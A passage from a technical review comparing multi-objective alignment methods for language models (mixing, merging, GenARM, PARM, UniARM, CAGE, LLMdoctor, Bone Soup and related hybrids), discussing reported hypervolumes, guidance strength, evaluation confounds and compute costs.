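In the CAGE study, the specialists also had adapters of a higher rank (64) than GenARM's guides (4). For the same matrices, a rank-64 adapter contains 16 times as many numbers as a rank-4 adapter, which might favour mixing. But LoRA software usually multiplies the adapter's correction by a scaling constant divided by the rank. With the settings Chen and colleagues list, this factor would be 1/64 for the specialists and 2 for the guides, so the larger adapters may have changed the model less. In either case, mixing led GenARM by only 3% in hypervolume and 1% in mean inner product, which is too little to establish which method is better.

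The CAGE study also describes its mixing baseline inconsistently. In the main description of their experiment, Chen and colleagues write that the baseline combines the specialists in parameter space, which would be merging. But their implementation notes describe a weighted sum of logits, with two forward passes per token, and cite the official mixing code. The notes are more specific, so the baseline was probably mixing.

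All three studies may have guided the base model too weakly when they ran GenARM. In GenARM's original experiment, the exponent on the harmlessness guide went up to 5. In the later studies' safety test, the exponents were the preference weights, so the harmlessness guide's exponent was at most 1, even when a user asked only for harmlessness. These numbers are not exactly comparable, because an exponent's effect also depends on how the guide was trained. Still, weak harmlessness guidance would lower GenARM's mean inner product in particular, because users who asked for harmless answers would get answers that were not harmless enough.

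PARM and UniARM had more training than the methods they beat. On the safety test, Xie and colleagues trained both for two passes over the data, but trained the specialists and GenARM's guides for only one. On a later test with three objectives, PARM and UniARM had three passes and GenARM had one. But the extra training does not explain all of PARM's success. When Lin and colleagues trained PARM and GenARM for one pass each on a task with three objectives, PARM still led on both measures. Compared with the safety test, its lead was larger in hypervolume but smaller in mean inner product.

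The disagreement over PARM and GenARM is also about whether one guide for all objectives is better than several. Lin and colleagues argue that separately trained guides conflict with each other, and their results and those of Xie and colleagues support a single guide. In the CAGE study, separate guides did better. When Carleton and colleagues tested MAVIS, its separate value models also gave better trade-offs than a single value model that takes the weights as input. They used value models instead of autoregressive reward models, so their result does not directly contradict PARM's.

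The design of a single guide also makes a large difference. PARM's full design reached a hypervolume of 113.4. When Lin and colleagues replaced its adapter with an older design, in which the preference weights control only a few scaling factors, the hypervolume fell to 101.8, about the same as GenARM's 99.3. When they instead kept PARM's adapter but removed the part that all weightings share, it fell to 104.4.

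### How much of CAGE's lead comes from stronger guidance?

CAGE used the same guides as GenARM but gave them much more influence. On the safety test, each guide started as a copy of the base model, so GenARM's token score can be rewritten as

$$\log\pi_{\text{base}}+\sum_i w_i\log\pi_i \;=\; 2\log\pi_{\text{base}}+\sum_i w_i\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{base}}}$$

The last term is the change the guides learned in training. GenARM gives the base model twice as much weight as this change. CAGE uses the log-ratios directly and divides them by a constant τ, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, so the learned change can have ten times as much weight as the base model.

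Suppose the base model gives token A a probability 20 times that of token B, and the guides' weighted log-ratio favours B by 1. In GenARM, the base model's preference for A counts for 2 × ln 20 = 6.0 and the guides' preference for B counts for 1, so GenARM chooses A. In CAGE at full strength, the base model's preference counts for ln 20 = 3.0 and the guides' for 10, so CAGE chooses B.

The objectives in CAGE usually have less than their full influence. Chen and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the penalty for departing from the base model is τ times the number of objectives, or 0.2 here, plus an extra penalty for making any token much less likely. Without the extra penalty, the learned change would count five times as much as the base model, which is still ten times the learned change's relative influence in GenARM.

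The experiment did not include GenARM with equally strong guidance and no game, so it is unclear how much the game itself contributes. The strength of the guidance seems to matter, since raising τ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the hypervolume from 271 to 219. Even 219 is about twice GenARM's score in the main test, but the experiment that varied τ used a different set of weightings.

The choice of weightings may affect the hypervolume considerably. CAGE considers only the base model's most likely tokens as candidates. The main test used 50 candidates and gave a hypervolume of 261, while the additional experiment used 10, 20 or 100 and gave hypervolumes between 313 and 329. There is no obvious reason for 50 candidates to do worse than both 20 and 100. A more likely cause is that the additional experiment covered the whole range of weights, while the main plot covers only helpfulness weights from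 0.1 to 0.8.

Chen and colleagues also applied the game to PARM's guide, using its scores with all the weight on one objective and then with all the weight on the other. This raised the hypervolume from 102.6 to 176.6 and the mean inner product from 0.502 to 0.667. This version also used τ = 0.1, so the same question about guidance strength applies.

CAGE is also slower. It took 67 seconds per prompt on an A100 GPU, compared with 22 for GenARM and 14 for PARM, because it has to solve the game at every token. In the time CAGE takes to write one response, GenARM could write three, and a reward model could choose the best. None of the three studies compared the methods with equal computation.

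### Three objectives and larger base models

The researchers ran further tests on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, using prompts from HH-RLHF. One of these tests used the proxy-tuned mixture instead of ordinary mixing.

| Study and models | Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARM study: Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1.1B guides | Proxy-tuned mixture | 42.9 | 0.92 |
| | GenARM | 44.4 | 0.93 |
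| | PARM | 82.1 | 1.42 |
| UniARM study: Tulu-2-13B with 7B guides | GenARM | 97.4 | 1.07 |
| | PARM | 119.2 | 1.21 |
| | UniARM | 125.6 | 1.34 |
| CAGE study: Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1.1B guides | GenARM | 7.17 | 0.684 |
| | CAGE | 7.26 | 0.723 |

GenARM's hypervolume was 44.4 in one study and 7.17 in another, even though both used the same base model, guide model and dataset. This example shows why hypervolumes from different papers should not go into one ranking.

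CAGE's large lead on the safety test almost disappeared on this one, where it beat GenARM by 1% in hypervolume and 6% in mean inner product on 200 prompts. GenARM did better when all the weight was split between harmlessness and humour. Chen and colleagues suggest that there was less to improve when helpfulness had no weight, because Meta had already trained the base model to be harmless.

UniARM's lead over PARM was also smaller than on the safety test, at 5% in hypervolume and 11% in mean inner product. The proxy-tuned mixture and GenARM scored nearly the same.

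The largest base model in these multi-objective tests was Alpaca-65B, with 7B guides. Lin and colleagues found PARM ahead of GenARM, with a hypervolume of 121.7 against 114.8 and a mean inner product of 3.46 against 1.81. The CAGE study again found the reverse, with GenARM at a hypervolume of 262.2 and a mean inner product of 0.722, and PARM at 222.0 and 0.657. CAGE scored higher than both, at 356.3 and 0.828. None of the teams trained 65B specialists, so these studies provide no direct evidence on whether guiding does better than ordinary mixing or merging at this size.

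### Scores from the training signal

Another difficulty is that the reward models that score the answers are sometimes also used in training, as they were for the specialists in Shi and colleagues' summary and assistant experiments. A specialist can learn the quirks of its reward model, for example by using phrases that tend to score well. Those phrases then raise its final score even if people would not rate them highly.

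This problem affects both mixing and merging, because they use the same specialists, but it could still favour the method that preserves more of what the specialists learned, including their quirks. The reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness were fine-tuned from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, so they are rather weak judges of a 7B model's answers.

Xie and colleagues seem to have labeled UniARM's training pairs with the same reward models that scored the test answers, and this overlap could affect the ranking itself. They also used the preference weights to combine the reward models' scores into the overall labels, and the mean inner product measures something very close to that weighted combination.

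Without the overall labels, UniARM's hypervolume fell from 129.2 to 123.5 and its mean inner product fell from 3.58 to 3.23. PARM's scores were 109.0 and 2.75, so more than half of UniARM's lead remained. This remaining lead probably comes from the adapter design and perhaps from the labels for single objectives.

### Tests with GPT-4 models as judges

A separate judge avoids this overlap. In GenARM's original experiment, GPT-4 compared each method's answers to 500 prompts with those of the unguided Alpaca-7B, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. GenARM gave better trade-offs than merging and was about as good as models retrained for each weighting. The experiment did not include mixing.

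In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared a new guiding method with merging, mixing, GenARM and retraining. They call the frozen base model the patient and the smaller guide the doctor. At generation time, LLMdoctor multiplies the base model's probabilities by the weighted probabilities of one doctor per objective, as GenARM does, but it trains the doctors differently.

GenARM learns from labels for whole responses, and Shen and colleagues argue that this can give high rewards to unimportant words such as "and". LLMdoctor first estimates which tokens matter. It gives the base model two different prompts, one asking for thorough, accurate help and the other telling it that it will lose points for explanations and examples. It then measures how much each token's log-probability differs between the two prompts. If Δ_t is the size of this gap for token t, the token's importance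 is

$$S_t=\tanh\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\Delta_t}{\text{average gap in the response}}\right)$$

The smoothing constant τ is set to 0.5. Tokens with an importance of 0.5 or less get no reward. Other tokens get a reward of S_t in the preferred response of each pair and −S_t in the rejected one.

Suppose a preferred response has four tokens with gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 1.6 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the importance scores are 0.38, 0.38, 1.00 and 0.66, and only the last two tokens get a reward. The filter is fairly lenient because a token passes if its gap is more than about 27% of the average.

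The doctor is then trained on every continuous stretch of tokens in a response. Training pushes its probability for each stretch towards the ratio of the text's value after the stretch to its value before it. A 100-token response contains 5,050 such stretches, whereas GenARM's training uses one label per pair of responses. For the multi-objective test, Shen and colleagues trained one doctor for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

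GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. LLMdoctor gave better trade-offs than all the other methods across the range of weights. Shen and colleagues plot the Pareto fronts but report no hypervolume or mean inner product, so the tables above cannot include this result. They trained the specialists for merging with β = 0.01, the same low value as in the PARM and UniARM studies.

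In another comparison, of overall quality on 300 HH-RLHF prompts, LLMdoctor won 62.1% of the time against GenARM and 61.0% against a DPO model, counting ties as half a win. With 300 prompts, the standard error is at most 2.9 percentage points, so both results are clearly above 50%. GenARM's 52.3% against the DPO model is too close to 50% to show a difference. These comparisons show that LLMdoctor is a strong guide, but they do not measure how well it balances several objectives.

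In a further test of general quality, Tulu-2-70B guided by a 7B doctor model reached a length-corrected win rate of 82.5% against a fixed reference model, compared with 82.0% for a 70B model fully fine-tuned with DPO. The difference is smaller than the sampling error, but it is still useful that a 7B guide can match the results of fine-tuning a 70B model.

All the experiments in this section used reward models or GPT-4 models as judges, and tested language models from the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Tulu 2 families, which are small or old by current standards. Karmakar and colleagues' Swiss-Knife comparison used the newer Qwen2.5-7B, also with an automated judge. Automated judges can rank methods incorrectly. In Jang and colleagues' test of merging, GPT-4 rated the merged model higher, but people preferred the prompted one. A newer base model could also change the results, for example because current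 models tend to merge better.

### The worst-served objective

The weighted reward does not suit every method. Son and colleagues' Robust Multi-Objective Decoding tries to raise the lowest of the rewards. Suppose it scores 2.2 on each of two objectives, while another method scores 4 and 1. With equal weights, the other method has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.2, but its lower score is less than half of 2.2. Ranking the methods by mean inner product would penalise Robust Multi-Objective Decoding for putting the lowest reward ahead of the average, as it was designed to do.

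This choice of measure can also change whether mixing or merging ranks higher. In the assistant task with three objectives, mixing had the higher weighted reward at equal weights, but merging had the higher minimum reward, 0.22 against 0.15. Across all ten weightings, mixing had the higher weighted reward at seven, and merging had the higher minimum at six. The minimum depends on the scales of the three reward models, so a developer who cares about the lowest-scoring objective should first put the scores on a common scale.

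## Does combining the methods work better than using one?

In *Merge and Guide* (2025), Xie and colleagues found that guiding a merged model can score higher than mixing or merging alone. Their method averages specialist models into one according to the user's preference weights, then steers the merged model with value models. Much of the improvement comes from training the specialists differently before merging them. The method also requires fine-tuning the base model, which removes a main convenience of guiding.

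### Specialists trained on blended rewards

The first stage is Bone Soup, which trains each specialist on a blend of the rewards and calculates the merging coefficients from the blends. If there are two objectives and each specialist gives its own objective a share b, the earlier rule λ = B⁻¹w becomes

$$\lambda_1=\frac{w_1+b-1}{2b-1},\qquad \lambda_2=1-\lambda_1$$

With b = 0.7, a user who wants 0.6 helpfulness and 0.4 harmlessness gets coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25.

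Both coefficients are non-negative only if w₁ lies between 1 − b and b. If w₁ varies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, five of the eleven weightings meet this condition with b = 0.7, and only three with b = 0.6. At b = 0.6, a user who wants only helpfulness gets coefficients of 3 and −2. Those values broke an ordinary merged model in Shi and colleagues' test, but they should be less disruptive in Bone Soup because its specialists were trained on more similar goals.

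Xie and colleagues prove that Bone Soup achieves a higher weighted reward than ordinary merging over a central range of weights, from about 0.12 to 0.88 if b = 0.7. The proof assumes two quadratic rewards, each equally steep in every direction, with one steeper than the other. It gives no guarantee for weights near 0 or 1, where ordinary merging returns almost exactly the specialist that the user wants. In the earlier two-parameter example, a blend of 0.6 and 0.4 puts the midpoint at (2, −0.58), very close to the optimum of (2, −0.6).

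Blending can also make training more stable. In a question-answering experiment, a model trained only for factuality moved away from its starting model so quickly that the researchers had to stop training early. Training on blended rewards was steadier and produced more factual answers, even though factuality had less weight in the reward. Xie and colleagues suggest that the other rewards correct some of a single reward model's mistakes.

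To choose b, they train specialists at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual steps and keep the value that gives the largest hypervolume. This can increase training compute by as much as 60%, but the choice of b made little difference. For factuality and relevance, the hypervolume was 0.33 to 0.35, compared with 0.28 for rewarded soups.

After merging, Bone Soup moves the parameters a further 10% to 50% away from the starting model, with the percentage chosen on validation data. Xie and colleagues describe no such step for the mixing and merging baselines, so some of Bone Soup's lead may come from this extra movement.

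### Two kinds of value model

The second stage guides the merged model with either explicit or implicit value models. An explicit value model is an ordinary value model, here a copy of Llama-2-7B that scores every possible next token in one pass. The stage uses the usual guiding rule, with the guidance strength written γ instead of 1/β.

An implicit value model needs no extra training. It is the log-ratio between a Bone Soup specialist and the base model, the same quantity that makes mixing a form of guiding. If the developer merges these specialists to form the guide, using the same method as in the first stage, the guide should be the same model as the one it steers. The rule then becomes

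$$\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{merged}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{merged}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}\right)^{\gamma}=\;\frac{\pi_{\text{merged}}^{\,1+\gamma}}{\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,\gamma}}$$

Suppose the merged model gives one token a probability of 0.3 and another 0.2, while the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.2. With γ = 1, the first token becomes 4.5 times as likely as the second, instead of 1.5 times. Decoding-time realignment uses this adjustment to weaken the KL penalty after training, and γ = 1 corresponds to halving β. A merged implicit guide therefore only amplifies what the merged model has already learned about the objectives, and a developer could apply the same adjustment to an ordinary merged or mixed model.

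### Does a fixed base model limit guidance?

Xie and colleagues argue that guiding works best when the base model already suits the user's preferences, because a guide can do little if the likely tokens are poor. They tested this on Reddit summaries, with faithfulness and summary quality as the objectives. They used an explicit value model, at a range of strengths, to guide three fixed models: the base model, a faithfulness specialist and a summary-quality specialist.

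Each fixed model stayed within a small region of trade-offs, regardless of the strength. Merging a separate model for each weighting produced a much wider and better Pareto front.

The experiment shows that stronger guidance from this kind of value model could not replace a change of base model on this task. It is weak evidence about guiding in general, because explicit value models did poorly here even with a merged base. Adding separate value models to Bone Soup raised its hypervolume by only 0.7%, and adding a merged value model lowered it by 2.4%. The value model for faithfulness was also slower and less stable to train than those for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Value models that barely improve a merged model may be too weak to steer a fixed one, so the fixed base is not necessarily why guidance fell short.

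Bone Soup also covered a wide Pareto front without a guiding model, so the contrast mainly shows the effect of merging. In the safety tests described earlier, autoregressive reward models produced a good range of trade-offs from a frozen Alpaca-7B. A stronger test would use these reward models to guide both frozen and merged models, or repeat the experiment with helpfulness and humour, where explicit value models worked best.

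### How much does guiding add?

The main experiment used Llama-2-7B and three pairs of objectives. The table gives the hypervolumes.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Helpfulness and humour | Faithfulness and summary quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.99 | 3.52 | 2.65 |
| Mixing (MOD) | 6.22 | 8.22 | 2.02 |
| Merging (rewarded soups) | 6.05 | 8.54 | 2.05 |
| Bone Soup alone | 6.87 | 9.46 | 2.56 |
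| Bone Soup, separate explicit guides | 7.18 | 10.95 | 2.58 |
| Bone Soup, merged explicit guide | 7.04 | 10.09 | 2.50 |
| Bone Soup, separate implicit guides | 7.12 | 9.65 | 2.64 |
| Bone Soup, merged implicit guide | 7.17 | 9.65 | 2.72 |

With separate explicit guides, the combination beat mixing by 15.3% and Bone Soup alone by 4.4% on helpfulness and harmlessness. On helpfulness and humour, it beat rewarded soups by 28.3% and Bone Soup alone by 15.8%. Better merging therefore accounts for about two thirds of the lead over mixing on the first pair, and guiding accounts for more than 60% of the lead over rewarded soups on the second.

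Training problems may explain why guiding helped so much with humour. The humour specialist repeatedly moved too far from its starting model, so the researchers had to stop its training early. Explicit value models do not depend on that specialist, because they learn by predicting rewards. Implicit value models carry over its faults, and they improved on Bone Soup by only 2%. With a better humour specialist, the explicit value models might have helped less.

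The percentages also depend on how the researchers calculate hypervolume. On summaries, Bone Soup's lead over the better of mixing and merging is 25% in this table but 81% in the team's earlier paper, *Bone Soups*.

The best simple method varies by task. Mixing beats merging by 3% on helpfulness and harmlessness, but merging is ahead by 4% with humour and by 1% on summaries. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, mixing was usually better. *Bone Soups* reports the opposite order on summaries, with mixing narrowly ahead (0.62 against 0.61), so gaps this small do not establish a ranking.

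The reward models that score the answers also provided the training signal for the specialists and explicit value models. As a check, Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare answers with those of the base model. On both helpfulness pairs, Bone Soup with a merged explicit guide had a better front than rewarded soups. The researchers did not test Bone Soup alone this way, so the comparison does not show whether the guide improved the answers. GPT-4's scores also followed the weights less consistently than the reward models' scores, which Xie and colleagues attribute to GPT-4 and the reward models having different preferences.

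### Merged or separate value models

Merging the explicit value models reduced the hypervolume by 1.9% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 7.9% on the pair with humour and 3.1% on summaries. Merging the implicit ones caused no loss and slightly improved the results on two of the three pairs. The value models seem to merge well for the same reason specialists do. When a merged value model guided the base model, the rewards generally lay above the straight line between those from the two original value models.

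Xie and colleagues also report that merged value models follow the user's weights better than separate ones. They measure this with a controllability score, which is the share of all pairs of weightings in which each objective's reward rises when its weight rises and falls when its weight falls.

In the invented example from the first section, results A to D have helpfulness scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1 as the weight on helpfulness falls, and harmlessness scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5. Five of the six pairs are in the right order. In the sixth, C has more weight on harmlessness than B but a lower harmlessness score. The controllability score is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Like rank correlation, it ignores the size of each change.

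| Guides | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Helpfulness and humour | Faithfulness and summary quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, separate | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.945 |
| Explicit, merged | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Implicit, separate | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| Implicit, merged | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

The merged guides were never worse, but their largest advantage in the table could be due to chance. Eleven weightings make 55 pairs, so a score of 0.945 means 52 correct pairs and 0.982 means 54, a difference of two. Ordinary mixing and merging scored 1.000 on both pairs of objectives that include helpfulness, leaving no room for improvement.

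Xie and colleagues hypothesize that merging creates a single value function that changes smoothly with the weights, whereas separate value models can give conflicting signals. In theory, though, separate value models should have the advantage, since the weighted sum of exact values is the exact value of the combined reward.

### Cost and search

The clearest benefit of merging the value models is speed. In Xie and colleagues' timings, merging nearly halved the running time, bringing the explicit version close to mixing. Bone Soup on its own was still the fastest. Each explicit value model took an average of 22 GPU-hours to train, in addition to the time spent training the specialists.

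A wider search can improve results as much as guiding does. On summarization, Xie and colleagues combined a merged implicit guide with beam search, keeping four partial responses and comparing them every ten tokens. This raised the hypervolume to 2.93, about 8% above the best result without beam search, but nearly doubled the running time. They did not try beam search with Bone Soup alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the guide.

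### Choosing the combination during generation

Other hybrids combine the specialists differently depending on the text. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces HoE, which starts with one adapter per objective and merges some of them into new adapters for intermediate weightings. Small networks called routers, trained while the adapters stay frozen, then set how much of each adapter to use in each part of the model, based on the text so far. In the paper's tests with two objectives, HoE had better fronts than both mixing and rewarded soups.

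Later comparisons were less favourable. *Evolutionary Soups*, which also adjusts the combination layer by layer, found that HoE, mixing and merging all produced roughly the same curve between the two specialists on a safety task. Its method trains 20 to 40 small routing networks with an evolutionary algorithm and selects the one that best suits the user's weights. This method had the highest average weighted reward of the adjustable methods on all three tasks, but on the assistant task it still did worse than retraining for each weighting. The paper attributes this gap to the frozen specialists, which limit what any combination of them can do.

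*Collab* (2025) combines several aligned models with a guiding score. At each step, the method estimates the long-term reward of letting each model continue, then takes the next token from the model with the highest estimate. Unlike mixing, it never averages the models' predictions.

### Training specialists to work together

Other research supports Bone Soup's central idea of preparing specialists for the merge during training. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on math or code and merged them. As the code specialist's share rose, accuracy on a set of math problems fell from about 85% to below 50%. Some decline is expected because the code specialist is weaker at math, but no merged model matched both specialists. When each copy instead trained on 70% of its own subject and 30% of the other, the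 merged models did well on both over a wide range of coefficients. The experiment supports the idea but doesn't test it for alignment, because the copies learned skills from examples rather than training on conflicting rewards. *VC-Soup* (2026) changes the data differently, keeping only training examples that are consistent across the different values so that the specialists interfere less when merged.

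*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) trains specialists together for mixing, giving each reward its own learned prefix on one shared model. The method runs all the prefixes in a single batch, combines their logits, and then subtracts the logits of another prefix trained to represent bad answers.

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) applies the same principle to merging. Its method, LambdaMix, trains one adapter per objective simultaneously. At each training step, it chooses a weighting, merges the adapters using that weighting, generates responses with the merged model, and combines the rewards using the same weighting. The adapters therefore learn from the mixtures that users will later request.

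On helpfulness and harmlessness, LambdaMix had a larger hypervolume than every merging baseline on four newer models, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.6-27B. With Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights on the two objectives moved the helpfulness score by 1.93 and the harmlessness score by 1.98, compared with 0.30 and 0.38 for a model that took those weights in its prompt. At equal weights, LambdaMix beat all ten separately trained models on both objectives, including those trained for that weighting. HoE beat LambdaMix on one of the four models, Olmo 3 7B.

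Karouzos and Aletras did not include multi-objective decoding or any guiding method in their comparison. Training the adapters to work together makes it harder to add an objective later, as with Bone Soup.
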